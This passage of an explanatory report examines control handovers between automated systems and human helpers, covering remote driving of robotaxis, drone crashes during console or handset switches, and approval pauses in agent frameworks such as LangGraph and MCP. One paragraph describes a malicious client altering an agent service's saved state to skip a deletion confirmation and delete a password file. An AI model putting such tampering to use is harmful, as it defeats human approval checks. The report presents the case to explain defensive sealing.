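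Stopping the car does not settle who has control, though, and messages can get lost. For example, the car may approve the return to self-driving, but the helper never receives the approval and keeps turning the wheel. The simplest protection is for the car to keep the only official record of who is driving and ignore commands from anyone else. The helper's screen should display that record, since the helper's last request may not have gone through. On a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary), the five experts rated such a display 1.8 on average, both for the two handovers and for the driving in between.

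The sequence is a reasonable design, but it combines several experts' ideas, and none of them proposed all of it. Four of the five experts included the safe stop, and three had the car monitor the helper's driving. Only two had the car check its own confidence before resuming, and only one had the car approve the takeover. Wolf and Diermeyer did not try the sequence on a vehicle. They later tested a screen design with 36 people, who clicked through a series of photographs to give a car advice.

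Tesla's rule matches the first half of the sequence fairly well, since remote driving starts only when the car is stopped and the software allows it. Tesla's letter does not describe how a helper gives control back.

### Driving with a delayed picture

A remote driver also has less information than somebody in the car. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) explains that remote drivers struggle to judge speed, acceleration, distance and the slope of the road, and cannot feel the pedals respond. The experts Wolf and Diermeyer interviewed wanted displays and sound to replace some of this missing information. For remote driving, they gave the maximum score of 2 to the steering angle, the turn signals and the noise outside the car. In Houston, a driver in the seat would probably have felt the car tilt as it left the road for the grassy slope.

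The network delays both the picture sent to the helper and the command sent back to the car. Tesla did not answer Markey's question about its delays. If its delays are similar to Waymo's median of 150 milliseconds each way for US centres, a remote driver's reaction takes effect 0.3 seconds later than that of a driver in the car. The table shows how far the car travels in that time, and how far it travels if the driver also needs one second to react, not counting braking distance.

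| Speed | Distance in 0.3 s of network delay | Distance with a 1 s reaction as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 mph | 5 cm | 23 cm |
| 2 mph | 27 cm | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 5.8 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 17.4 m |

At 30 mph, a car travels roughly its own length during the delay alone, which is a good reason for Tesla's speed cap. At 0.4 mph it travels only a few centimetres, but the gap between the concrete mixer and the SUV in Dallas may have been no bigger than that.

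Delay also makes steering harder. A helper who turns the wheel and sees no change for 0.3 seconds may turn it further. When both movements take effect, the car swings too far, and the helper corrects too late in the other direction. People can probably learn to allow for a steady delay, but the delay on a mobile network varies. Waymo says in its letter that it has never used remote driving because of this sensitivity to delay.

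There is no single delay at which remote driving becomes unsafe, because the danger depends on the speed and on how much room the car has. One of the experts interviewed by Wolf and Diermeyer listed the delay requirement among the questions that researchers still have to answer. In the meantime, a company could tie its speed limit to the delay it measures. If the car may travel at most a distance *d* before a command takes effect, and the total network delay is *t*, its speed should not exceed

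*v* = *d* ÷ *t*.

With half a metre to spare and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit is about 3.7 mph. If the delay rises to one second, the limit falls to about 1.1 mph. Tesla checks the quality of the connection before a helper starts to drive, but it does not say in its letter whether it lowers the 10 mph cap if the connection gets worse during the drive.

### Steering compared with giving commands

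If steering a car remotely is so difficult, a helper might do better to give it commands such as "bypass from left" and let its software steer. Tener and Lanir built a prototype of such a system and showed it to 14 people. Twelve had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, several of them in the army, and the other two had helped develop remote-driving systems.

The prototype consisted of 175 linked screens with simulated street scenes. Participants used it in video calls lasting about 90 minutes to deal with a police roadblock, a static obstacle and a busy junction, and described their thoughts as they went. They then filled in two standard questionnaires. They rated its usability 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), which is almost exactly the average of 21 earlier studies of other systems. They gave it 0.9 for usefulness and 1.1 for how pleasant it was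 to use, on a scale from −2 to 2.

Thirteen of the 14 participants thought that guiding a vehicle by commands was realistic and desirable, even though most were used to a steering wheel and pedals. But four of the 13 said it depended on the situation, and one estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten. At the busy junction, four participants would have preferred to steer. One of them wanted to be able to change an action at once, for example if a motorcycle entered the junction. That is a fair objection to commands, although network delay also matters most for hazards that appear this suddenly.

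The participants also found that some commands were less clear than they sounded. Several were unsure about "progress slowly", and one asked whether the car would move a fixed distance and stop. A helper who expects the car to stop after a metre may be surprised if it keeps going. Before the helper confirms the command, the screen should show how far the car will move.

The study can't show whether steering or giving commands is better, because no participant steered. The pictures also did not move freely, so participants could not judge the speed of other vehicles, which is most of the difficulty at a busy junction. Tener and Lanir acknowledge these limits and planned a further study in which people would handle the same situations both ways, to compare how long each method takes, how demanding it is and how safe it is. They also doubt that commands save the helper's time, because a command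 is quick to give but the helper may still have to watch until the car is clear.

### Changing the car's limits

There is a way to help a car whose planner refuses every path without taking the steering away from it. Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, let the helper change the limits within which the planner works. The planner normally keeps the car between a left and a right boundary and does not let it go beyond a certain point on its path. If θ is the distance along the path, the last of these limits is

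θ ≤ θ_stop.

When there is an obstacle in the lane, the limit θ_stop is set just in front of the obstacle, so the planner can't find a way past. The helper moves θ_stop to the far side of the obstacle, and the planner works out a new path.

In one simulated example, a car stops because it has mistaken a smoking manhole cover for a solid obstacle:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The car stops in front of the smoke |
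| 31 s | After 25 seconds at a standstill, the car asks for help |
| 57 s | The helper moves the limit beyond the manhole |
| 61 s | The helper approves the car's new path, and the car sets off |
| 78 s | The helper returns control to the automated system |

The car stands still until the helper approves the path. While it moves, the helper watches and can stop it. The helper's system keeps repeating the approval so that the car doesn't act on an old one if the connection breaks. Before handing back control, the helper can also see the path that the automated system would take next. This usefully adds to the sequence from Wolf and Diermeyer, in which the car reports its confidence to the helper without showing the path it plans to take.

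In another example, a concrete barrier has fallen off a lorry, and the car can get round it only by breaking a traffic rule. The helper marks extra space the car can use, and the planner finds a path through that space.

This looks like a better first choice than remote steering, because the helper makes the judgement and the car does the precise driving. But it has only been demonstrated in two simulated scenes. A helper who is wrong about the obstacle can cause a crash, since the planner will drive straight through whatever it has been told to ignore. If the planning software itself has failed, changing its limits won't help, and only direct control or a person at the scene can move the car.

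### Planned handovers at crossings

Tesla's remote helpers take over when something has gone wrong. The Seoul robots reportedly hand over control at every crossing, even if nothing is wrong, which makes coordination a quite different problem.

The greatest advantage of calling a person at every kerb is that the robot doesn't have to notice that it needs help. A robot that misreads a crossing as clear would never ask for advice, but this rule catches that mistake too. Because the need for help is predictable, the robot can also send its request half a minute before it reaches the road. If no helper is free, it can wait on the pavement, where it obstructs a few pedestrians at most.

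Helping robots at every crossing requires a steady supply of staff. If 20 robots each make six crossings an hour, and each crossing takes two minutes of a helper's time, including the wait for a green light, helpers have 240 minutes of work an hour. That would keep four helpers constantly busy. The company would need more than four, because robots will sometimes reach crossings at the same time.

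The share of a route that a robot covers by itself is therefore a poor measure of its independence. On a 1,000-metre trip with two 10-metre crossings, a robot could travel 98% of the distance alone and still need a person twice. A car is also most likely to hit the robot at those crossings.

At a crossing, the remote helper has to take control before the robot leaves the kerb and should keep it until the robot reaches the other side. The helper also needs to know how long the light will stay green. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second takes eight seconds to cross a 12-metre road, so it should wait for the next green if only six seconds are left.

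The worst time for a delivery robot to lose its connection is halfway across a road. Stopping, the usual default for a machine in trouble, would leave it there. It would do better to continue to the nearer kerb if its sensors show a clear path. So even a company that uses remote operators for every crossing needs robots that can finish one without them.

The helper may not need to steer. Crossing a road in a straight line takes little skill with a joystick, and the hard part is deciding when to go. The helper could make that decision, then watch, ready to press stop, while the robot steered itself. A car approaching at 30 mph travels four metres during a network delay of 0.3 seconds, so the robot is better placed to react to it using its own sensors. Direct steering makes more sense if the dropped kerb is blocked, or if a crowd on the far side leaves no path that the software accepts.

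### When remote driving is worth the risk

The case for remote driving is strongest when a stuck car is doing harm and nothing else will move it quickly. If the car is blocking an ambulance and its planner rejects every suggestion, a helper who drives it ten metres at walking pace may save several minutes, which matters more than a scraped bumper.

Most of Tesla's five crashes do not sound urgent. The car in Houston was on a dead-end residential road, and one of the Austin cars was in an alley with no passengers. Unless something unreported made these cases urgent, sending a person to fetch the car would have taken longer but avoided a collision. Waymo seems to limit remote driving to fewer situations, since its 2 mph tool is only for cars that are partly blocking a high-speed road.

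When a helper drives, the car should still be able to refuse a command. Tener and Lanir sensibly suggest letting the helper overrule the car about a rule, such as not crossing a solid line, or a misreading, such as a shadow mistaken for an obstacle, but not about a clear physical obstacle, such as a wall. A car that followed this rule would have stopped short of the fence, the barricade, the SUV and the dumpster, provided its sensors had detected them.

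The car may be stuck because its software classifies a gap as too narrow. If the car can block every movement that brings it close to an object, the helper can't free it from between a lorry and an SUV, which is the sort of place where remote driving is supposed to help. A workable compromise would let the helper reduce the safety margin for one named object at a time, down to a few centimetres, with the car slowing down as the gap closes. The car would keep its normal margin for everything else and would never reduce it for anything that might be a person. If it still couldn't get out, somebody would have to go there and look at the gap from outside.

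## A drone lost while control moved between two consoles

An aircraft has to keep flying during a handover, whereas a car can stop before a remote driver takes over, so a wrong setting on the driver's desk has no effect until the car moves. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone that US Customs and Border Protection used for border patrols lost engine power when its pilot moved control from one ground console to another. The drone, which had a 66-foot wingspan, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, but injured nobody. NTSB (2007) described this as its first investigation of an unmanned aircraft accident.

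### A lever with two functions

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, normally flew the aircraft from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever" whose function, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

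| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Lets more light into the camera |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the camera's light setting |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Lets less light in |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, where it was harmless as long as the other console flew the aircraft.

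The pilot began a second shift at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards, a screen on the first console went blank and came back with frozen data. The pilot asked the Border Patrol agent to move, checked two settings on the second console and transferred control to it with the lever still in the middle. At some point the pilot phoned an instructor in a nearby building.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control moves to the second console |
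| 03:32:58 | The log shows that console's lever in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on a screen |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The ground station loses all data and video |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The warning appeared within four seconds, but nobody understood it. The station used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant a lost satellite link. The second console's main display also lacked engine data, because camera operators don't need it. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and told the technician that the second console had frozen too.

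NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) says it had not, and that a pilot who quickly recognised the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine. Instead, the crew switched off the ground transmitter, which triggered the aircraft's lost-link routine, a stored flight plan for when it loses contact. The plan called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but without an engine the aircraft could only glide, and it soon sank out of radio range. The instructor arrived, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then the crew could no longer contact the aircraft.

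### The skipped checklist

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot did not use the checklist for switching consoles, and no flight instructor was in the station. Customs and Border Protection had allowed this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The NTSB also blamed poor maintenance by General Atomics, weak supervision by the agency and the consoles' repeated freezing. A log listed 16 such failures since December 2005. Before this flight, a technician had responded to one by swapping the two consoles' processor cards, which may have moved the fault to the backup.

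The checklist had five items: switch on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", and match three levers to their positions on the other console. The pilot reported completing the first two but skipping the matching because of being in a hurry. A pilot working from memory could easily make this mistake, since the first two settings are the same every time, while matching requires looking at both consoles. The pilot had also flown the Predator B for only 27 hours, compared with 519 in the older Predator A, which has no condition lever. The pilot's training had left out the modules on handovers.

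The checklist also called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. Customs and Border Protection let a technician act as the second person, but the technician in the station that night did not do so. A second person reading out the lever positions would probably have caught the error.

Better discipline would not have removed the danger, though. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew had accidentally stopped the engine of a very similar drone while switching positions, but restarted it. Since two crews had done this in under two years, the NTSB sensibly made the first of its 17 recommendations to Customs and Border Protection that General Atomics modify the system to prevent accidental shutdowns. It also called for warnings ranked by urgency, a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link, a backup pilot within easy reach and a proper search for the cause of the freezing.

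### Matching the settings before a transfer

Control passed to a console whose settings did not match the drone's state. The same pilot operated both consoles, so the fault was not a disagreement about who was in control. A remote driver could cause a similar fault by taking over with the desk's steering wheel turned left while the car's wheels point straight ahead.

Suppose a drone is cruising with its throttle at 60%, and the throttle lever on the new console is at 0. The table shows four ways to switch control to that console.

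| Method | Throttle just after the switch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch immediately | 0% | The drone loses power |
| The pilot first moves the new lever to 60% | 60% | The pilot may forget |
| The system blocks the switch while the levers disagree | 60%, still under the old console | The old console may be failing |
| The new console copies the current throttle setting | 60% | It copies bad settings too |

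After the Nogales crash, someone proposed a block like the one in the third row. The NTSB could not tell whether it worked because neither the agency nor General Atomics had released the design details.

Engineers call the method in the last row bumpless transfer and use it widely in automatic control. The waiting controller tracks the active one by continually adjusting its own output to the same value, so the two outputs are equal when the switch happens, as MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer* explains.

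For example, an automatic speed controller might set the throttle *u*, in percent, by the formula

*u* = 2*e* + *m*,

where *e* is the number of knots by which the drone is too slow, and *m* is a correction that the controller builds up over time. If the drone is 5 knots too slow and *m* starts at 0, the controller will cut the throttle from 60% to 10% as soon as it takes over, although the drone needs more speed. With tracking, it sets *m* to 60 − 2 × 5 = 50 beforehand, so it starts at 60%. If the pilot raises the throttle to 64% before the switch, *m* rises to 54. Once in control, the controller changes *m* gradually to bring the drone up to speed.

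In the course notes *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, the waiting controller copies the value actually applied to the machine, which may differ from what the other controller calculated. This would have been safer at Nogales, because the first console had frozen while the aircraft's fuel valve was still open.

A physical lever is harder to match than a number in software, because it stays at 0 unless a motor moves it. The console could treat the lever's current position as 60% and respond only to movement, but the pilot could not then reduce power, because the lever is already at the bottom of its range. A motorised lever or a slider on a screen avoids this problem.

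A smooth switch can also preserve an existing error. Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer quoted in ISA Interchange, says that in his plants nearly everyone expects an automatic controller to adopt the current reading as its target when it takes over. A drone controlled this way that should be flying at 100 knots but is flying at 95 would stay at 95 until somebody changed the target.

### The same fault in a delivery drone

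Nineteen years after Nogales, a mismatched switch brought down a 39 kg delivery drone in England. AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025), a report by the UK's air accident investigators, describes test flights between a farm and a field next to a hospital in Coventry. The main pilot controlled the drone from several miles away. A safety pilot at the hospital could use a short-range handset to take over the flying or "disarm" the drone by cutting power to its motors.

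On 25 March 2025, the drone took off from the farm while the handset's switch was still set to "disarm". It came within range of the handset 52 seconds later, and its motors stopped at once. Disarming also disabled the parachute, so the drone fell from 60 metres into a wood open to the public, but it hit nobody. None of the pilots had touched a control or intended a handover.

To prevent this, the manufacturer had designed the drone to ignore a handset set to "disarm" until somebody moved its switch to "arm" and back, so that it responded only to a deliberate change. In November 2024, the manufacturer added a 200-millisecond filter to remove glitches in the handset's signal. The filter defeated the protection, and the manufacturer had not tested this case before releasing the update. Protection against mismatched settings therefore needs retesting after every software change, even one that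 seems unrelated to handovers.

The manufacturer has since corrected the software, and the operator has added a check that the two pilots' switches match. The manufacturer also argued that the safety pilot was unnecessary and that none of its other customers used one. Every extra controller does add settings that can be wrong, but removing the safety pilot would also remove the person best placed to see the drone as it lands.

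### Offer, acceptance and confirmation

Matching settings does not establish who is flying. Pilots who share an aircraft use a short spoken exchange for this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended it in FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) after numerous accidents in which pilots, particularly instructors and students, had misunderstood who had control. An instructor hands over to a student like this:

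| Step | Words | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Instructor: "You have the flight controls" | The student starts flying while the instructor still is, so two people are in control |
| Acceptance | Student: "I have the flight controls" | The instructor lets go before the student has taken over, so nobody is in control |
| Confirmation | Instructor: "You have the flight controls" | The instructor may have missed the acceptance and kept flying, so two people are in control |

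Whoever is flying keeps flying until the other person says "I have the flight controls". Both may briefly have their hands on the controls, which in the air is usually safer than neither having them. The FAA also recommends checking visually that the other person has taken the controls, because people sometimes say the words without doing it.

In an emergency, the instructor skips the offer, takes the controls and calmly says so. This works only if the student lets go, and the FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* warns that anxious learners can be "incredibly strong". AOPA's *Training Tip* quotes an NTSB finding that an aircraft in Durango, Colorado, went out of control on landing in May 2016 because the other pilot interfered with the controls after an instructor had taken over.

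The exchange would not have saved the Predator B, because the pilot had nobody to hand over to. Two pilots could also have said all three sentences correctly while the lever was in the wrong place, so a safe handover needs both the exchange and matched settings.

### When nobody is there to accept

The spoken exchange requires both parties to be present and have time to talk. A stuck agent may lack both. The cars waiting at dark traffic lights in San Francisco had no free helper, and those in Wuhan had probably lost their connection altogether. Sending a request only offers control, so in such cases the agent should follow the pilots' rule and keep control until somebody accepts it, even if all it can do is remain safely stopped.

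The crew at Nogales broke this rule when they switched off the transmitter. This in effect handed the aircraft to its lost-link routine, which needed a working engine but could neither reject the handoff nor reopen the fuel valve. If the aircraft had checked its engine before the routine took over, it could at least have alerted the crew while they were still in contact.

Time is the other difficulty. If the three sentences take five seconds, a drone flying at 60 knots covers about 150 metres in that time. Three network messages at 150 milliseconds each take only 0.45 seconds, during which the drone covers about 14 metres, but a helper who accepts before looking at the scene is only nominally in control. The agent therefore must offer control early, while it can still fly or drive safely by itself.

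Messages can also arrive twice. The offer and the confirmation can safely use the same words in a cockpit, but over a network a repeated offer could be mistaken for a confirmation, so the two need different labels. If the confirmation never arrives, the helper can't tell who has control, and sending more confirmations doesn't solve this because the last one could also be lost. Software systems often handle this with leases, which let control lapse unless its holder renews it.

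### What later drone rules require

NATO's *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness code for drones, forbids the station giving up control to disconnect until the receiving station has acknowledged the connection. It also requires that the crew can see clearly which workstation is in control, and that fuel shut-off controls have protection against accidental use and a quick way to reopen the valve. Its guidance on matching settings is weaker, calling for "particular attention" to keeping them identical before and after a handover. A checklist might satisfy that, and the Predator B had a checklist.

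The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025) prohibit drone pilots from handing over control during flight unless they arranged it before take-off and have a procedure to reduce the risk of losing control. Arranging the handover beforehand would be hard for a robotaxi, because nobody knows in advance which helper will answer, although its operator can prepare the procedure. The rule would not have applied at Nogales, where one pilot moved between consoles. EASA's *Remote pilot station*, a set of European certification conditions, covers only drones that are never handed from one station to another.

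The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, also warns in its *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that handovers between stations in different places may need extra security checks to stop unauthorised people from interfering. ICAO's newer standards, which apply from 26 November 2026, include certification requirements for the stations as well as the aircraft, according to Freight News. Certifying only the aircraft would have missed the main design fault at Nogales, because the Predator B's fuel valve closed as the console had commanded.

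## Software agents that pause for an answer and resume

Unlike a drone in flight, a software agent can usually wait for an answer without harm. When it resumes, though, it may repeat something it did before the pause or act on an outdated answer.

### How LangGraph pauses and resumes

LangGraph is a framework from the company LangChain for building agents out of separate steps. Developers place a function called "interrupt" wherever the agent needs an answer from a person. LangChain's documentation describes what happens next:

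1. The step calls the function with a question, such as "Pay £900 to Harlow Print?"
2. The function halts the step by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors.
3. LangGraph saves the state of the run. This saved state is a checkpoint, and a "thread ID" identifies the run it belongs to.
4. The question goes to the program that started the run, which shows it to a person. If the checkpoint is in a database, the agent's own process can now end.
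5. Hours later the person answers, and the program starts the run again with the answer and the same thread ID.
6. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs the interrupted step again. This time the function returns the answer, and the step continues past it.

Small mistakes can prevent a run from pausing or resuming. If the answer is sent with a different thread ID, LangGraph starts a new run with an empty state, and the old run stays paused. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, so if a developer wraps the question in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception and the run never pauses. If the code after the handler makes a payment, the agent may pay without anyone's approval.

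### Paying an invoice twice

The restart in step 6 can cause mistakes because LangGraph runs the interrupted step from its first line, so the agent repeats everything it did in that step before asking. If an agent pays an invoice, asks a manager to approve the payment and then files the invoice, all within one step, it will pay the invoice again when it resumes.

| Time | What the agent does | Total paid |
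|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:05 | Starts the step and pays Harlow Print £900 | £900 |
| Monday 16:05 | Asks the manager for approval, saves a checkpoint and shuts down | £900 |
| Tuesday 09:10 | Receives a "yes" and restarts the step | £900 |
| Tuesday 09:10 | Pays Harlow Print £900 again | £1,800 |
| Tuesday 09:10 | Reaches the question, receives the manager's answer and files the invoice | £1,800 |

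The agent would also pay twice if the manager said no, because any answer restarts the step. If the step asked two questions in turn after the payment, the agent would pay three times.

LangChain's documentation clearly warns that code before the question runs again when the run resumes, but it also says the run stops "at the exact point" of the question, so it is natural to expect the run to continue from there. In a post on LangChain's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, developers said they needed some work to happen exactly once before a person checked it. They could split each step in two, but thought this felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime".

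They had also found an internal flag that shows whether a step is resuming, but LangGraph sets the same flag when it retries a step after an error. If the agent skipped the payment whenever the flag was on, it would also skip it after a failed first attempt, and the supplier would not be paid. The extra procedure therefore seems worthwhile.

The simplest fix is for the agent to ask the manager in a step that does nothing else, and to make the payment in a later step. A restart then repeats only the question, and the manager can still stop the payment by saying no.

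A smaller gap remains, because the agent may crash after the bank has taken the payment but before LangGraph has recorded the step as complete, and a retry will then pay again. The payment therefore has to be idempotent, meaning that sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. The agent attaches a unique key to the payment, such as "Harlow-invoice-4417". The bank stores the key with the result and, if the key arrives again, returns the stored result without moving any money.

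The key must stay the same on every attempt. If the paying step generates a random key each time it runs, the bank will treat the retry as a new payment. The agent should build the key from the invoice number or generate it in an earlier step so that the checkpoint preserves it. The bank must also keep the key until the agent retries. If the bank deletes keys after 24 hours, an agent that crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday could pay twice.

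If the bank doesn't accept keys, the agent can search for an existing payment with that invoice number before it pays. This check is weaker, because two copies of the agent could search at the same moment, find nothing and both pay.

Making the payment idempotent would have been enough to prevent the second £900 payment in the example, but the agent would still have sent the first before the manager saw the invoice. The agent therefore needs both repairs.

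### An answer that arrives after the deadline

LangGraph waits for an answer indefinitely, so a developer who wants a deadline has to add one. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp. At 14:00 the agent asks a helper whether to refund or replace it, and at 14:30, having heard nothing, it sends a replacement. If the helper answers "refund" at 14:40 and the agent follows that answer, the customer gets both a replacement and a refund.

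The mix-up is worse if the agent has moved on to another question. A late "yes" to the earlier question, carrying only the thread ID, could be taken as the answer to "Delete this customer's record?" Each question therefore needs its own ID, and the answer has to include it. LangGraph gives each interrupt an ID, and LangChain tells developers to match answers to these IDs when several branches of a run ask questions at once.

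Within a single step, however, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose a step first asks "Is this invoice genuine?", receives a "yes" and then pauses at "Pay from the reserve account?" If a developer swaps the two questions during the pause, LangGraph will treat the old "yes" as approval to use the reserve account. Such changes are more likely during long waits, and Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* gives months or years as the typical wait for approvals in its long-running workflows.

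The question also needs an expiry time, after which the agent rejects any answer. A helper who answers late should see a message such as "This question closed at 14:30, and a replacement is on its way." If the agent silently discarded the answer, the helper would think the customer was getting a refund. A helper who still wants to change the outcome can give a new instruction to recall the parcel.

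If an answer arrives a fraction of a second before 14:30, the program handling the answer and the program running the timer may both find the question open, and both may act. To prevent this, each program should first try to change the question from "open" to "closed" in a single database operation that succeeds only if the question is still open. Only the program whose operation succeeds should then act.

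### Two people answer the same question

Companies often send a request to a group so that one person's absence doesn't delay it. Suppose Priya approves a payment and Tom rejects it a minute later. Without a rule for handling multiple answers, the agent might pay the invoice and then record it as rejected. If Tom had approved it too, the agent might have paid twice.

The usual remedy is to accept the first valid answer. That answer closes the question through the same single operation, and Tom then sees that Priya has already approved the payment. An answer is invalid if it comes from someone without authority to approve £900 or if the program can't read it, and the question must then stay open for somebody else. This rule also works when the network delivers Priya's click twice, because the question is already closed when the second copy arrives.

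The rule works poorly when the answers conflict about something serious. Tom may have rejected the payment because the supplier's bank details had changed overnight, a common sign of fraud. If the money hasn't been sent yet, a later "no" from someone with authority should cancel the payment. For large amounts, the company can require two approvals to guard against a hasty one.

### An approval for a plan that has changed

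While the manager is considering the £900 payment, the supplier may send a corrected invoice for £1,900, and the agent may update its plan. The manager then approves the £900 shown in the message. If the agent records only "invoice 4417: approved", it will pay £1,900.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact action. When the agent asks the question, it calculates a hash of the amount, the payee and the bank account, and stores the hash with the question. A hash is a short code that will almost certainly change if any character of the input changes. The agent calculates the hash again just before paying, and if the two hashes differ, it asks again.

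A hash of the invoice number alone would not change if the amount did. But a hash that includes the current time would never match, so the agent would keep asking for approval. For prices that change constantly, the helper can approve a limit, such as "this flight, up to £250", and the agent checks that the price is within it.

Sometimes the saved state passes through a program that an attacker might control. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a service that asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files. The service gives its saved state to the user's program, which must return it with the answer. In that state, a malicious program replaces the three files with a system password file and changes the marker from step 1 to step 2. The service then skips the confirmation and deletes the password file. To detect any change, the service has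 to seal the state with a secret key, because an attacker could recalculate an ordinary hash.

A hash or seal can't detect changes in the outside world. If a colleague paid the invoice by hand overnight, the plan still matches the approval, but the agent should not pay it again. LangChain therefore tells developers to reread outside information, such as prices, stock and policies, after a long pause and before acting. A robotaxi needs the same kind of recheck before it follows a helper's answer, although its wait lasts seconds rather than days.

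When a company keeps approvals in separate purchasing software, LangChain advises the agent to treat a resumed run only as a sign that the person has come back. The agent looks up the decision in the purchasing software and pauses again if there isn't one yet. An edited request needs a new approval.

### How current systems represent waiting

Developers can build all these protections themselves, but agents and tools from different companies also need a common way to signal that they are waiting. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate tasks to another. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes another standard for work that people and agents share.

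| System | How it represents a pause | Possible answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | An interrupt and a checkpoint | Any value the developer allows | Released |
| MCP | A result marked "input_required" | Accept, decline or cancel | Released, current version July 2026 |
| A2A | A task in the state "input required" or "authentication required" | A message to the task | Released, version 1.0 in March 2026 |
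| OpenAI's Agents SDK | A list of tool calls that need approval | Approve or reject | Released |
| CHAP | A question with a deadline and a default | One of the listed options | Draft from June 2026 |

MCP uses the term "elicitation" for asking the user a question. Under the July version, a tool that needs an answer ends the call with "input_required". The user's program asks the question, then sends the whole call again with the answer attached. Earlier versions kept the connection open until the user answered. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that any copy of the service can now handle the second call, which makes large services easier to run.

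However, this means that resuming is a retry. Körbächer tells developers to expect their code to start again from the top. According to US National Security Agency guidance cited in TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. A payment tool that pays before asking can therefore pay twice, as in the invoice trap.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* recommends that the saved state include who the user is, when the state expires and which request it belongs to. The service should use these details to reject answers that are late, from the wrong person or meant for a different request. The same valid answer could still arrive twice, so if an action must happen only once, the service has to keep its own record of the answers it has used.

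Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) also distinguishes "decline", when the user says no, from "cancel", when the user makes no choice, for example because they closed the window or the page failed to load. The agent might look for an alternative after a "decline" and ask again later after a "cancel".

MCP has users enter passwords and payment details on a separate web page, so neither the user's program nor the language model receives them. The login code that stopped the insurance agent would probably belong on such a page. In this case, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the service must check whether the user finished there.

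A2A represents waiting as a state of the task. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine states, including two pauses and four final states. A message to a task in a final state produces an error, so a late answer cannot restart finished work. Ghumare also warns that programs receiving task updates should expect duplicates. The question goes to the agent that delegated the task, so it may pass through several agents before it reaches a person, and each agent could reword it or answer it without asking anyone.

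Version 1.0 of A2A also lets a program list its tasks by state, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. This is useful if the program has lost its records, and could help a company find old unanswered questions. MCP's extension for long tasks is stricter. The user's program should keep the task's ID in permanent storage, according to Model Context Protocol, and the service may delete the task once its time limit has passed.

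OpenAI's toolkit lets developers require approval for individual tools. In one OpenAI example, the developer requires it for a tool that cancels customers' orders. The model can call the tool, but the run pauses until somebody approves or rejects the call. This builds in the first repair for the invoice agent, because the agent asks before it acts. The program can also save the paused run and resume it after the decision, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*.

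OpenAI's *Human in the loop* explains that each approval normally covers one tool call, but a developer can extend it to every later use of the same tool in that run. A manager who approves cancelling order 123 on those terms also approves cancelling order 456, without seeing it. This is a bad idea for a tool that cancels orders, though it may be fine for one that looks up the weather.

The software for these pauses exists, but it is harder to tell how often people use them. MCP's main toolkits have close to half a billion downloads a month, but that figure covers every use of MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes the company's adoption of the July version, and Google Cloud's product reference *REST Resource* includes A2A's two pause states. The database company Supabase had wanted to offer elicitation for some time, but its service could not easily keep a connection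 open. It now plans to have its tools ask before they delete data.

### The proposed Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

Shahid and colleagues at Brightbeam AI designed CHAP to record who asked, answered, approved and handed over what. A central program called the coordinator checks each message, updates the task and adds the message to a permanent log. The update and the log entry have to succeed or fail together. The coordinator rejects any message whose identifier it has already received.

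CHAP calls its timed questions "whispers". In one example, an employee asks a company's chatbot whether parental leave covers adoption, and the policy doesn't say. The chatbot sends the human resources team a question with a deadline and three possible answers (the same leave, different leave, or case by case). If nobody replies in time, the answer defaults to "case by case", which is a good choice because it promises the employee nothing and leaves the decision to a person.

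More worryingly, the chatbot stores the reply and gives it to every later employee who asks, so one hurried click in human resources determines what they are all told. The stored answer should at least have an owner and a review date.

An agent can also decline to decide and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a lack of authority. The log records this separately from a timeout or a failure. Human reviewers can abstain too, much as a robotaxi's helper should be able to answer "I cannot tell". The company can use the reason to decide whether to find more information or somebody with more authority.

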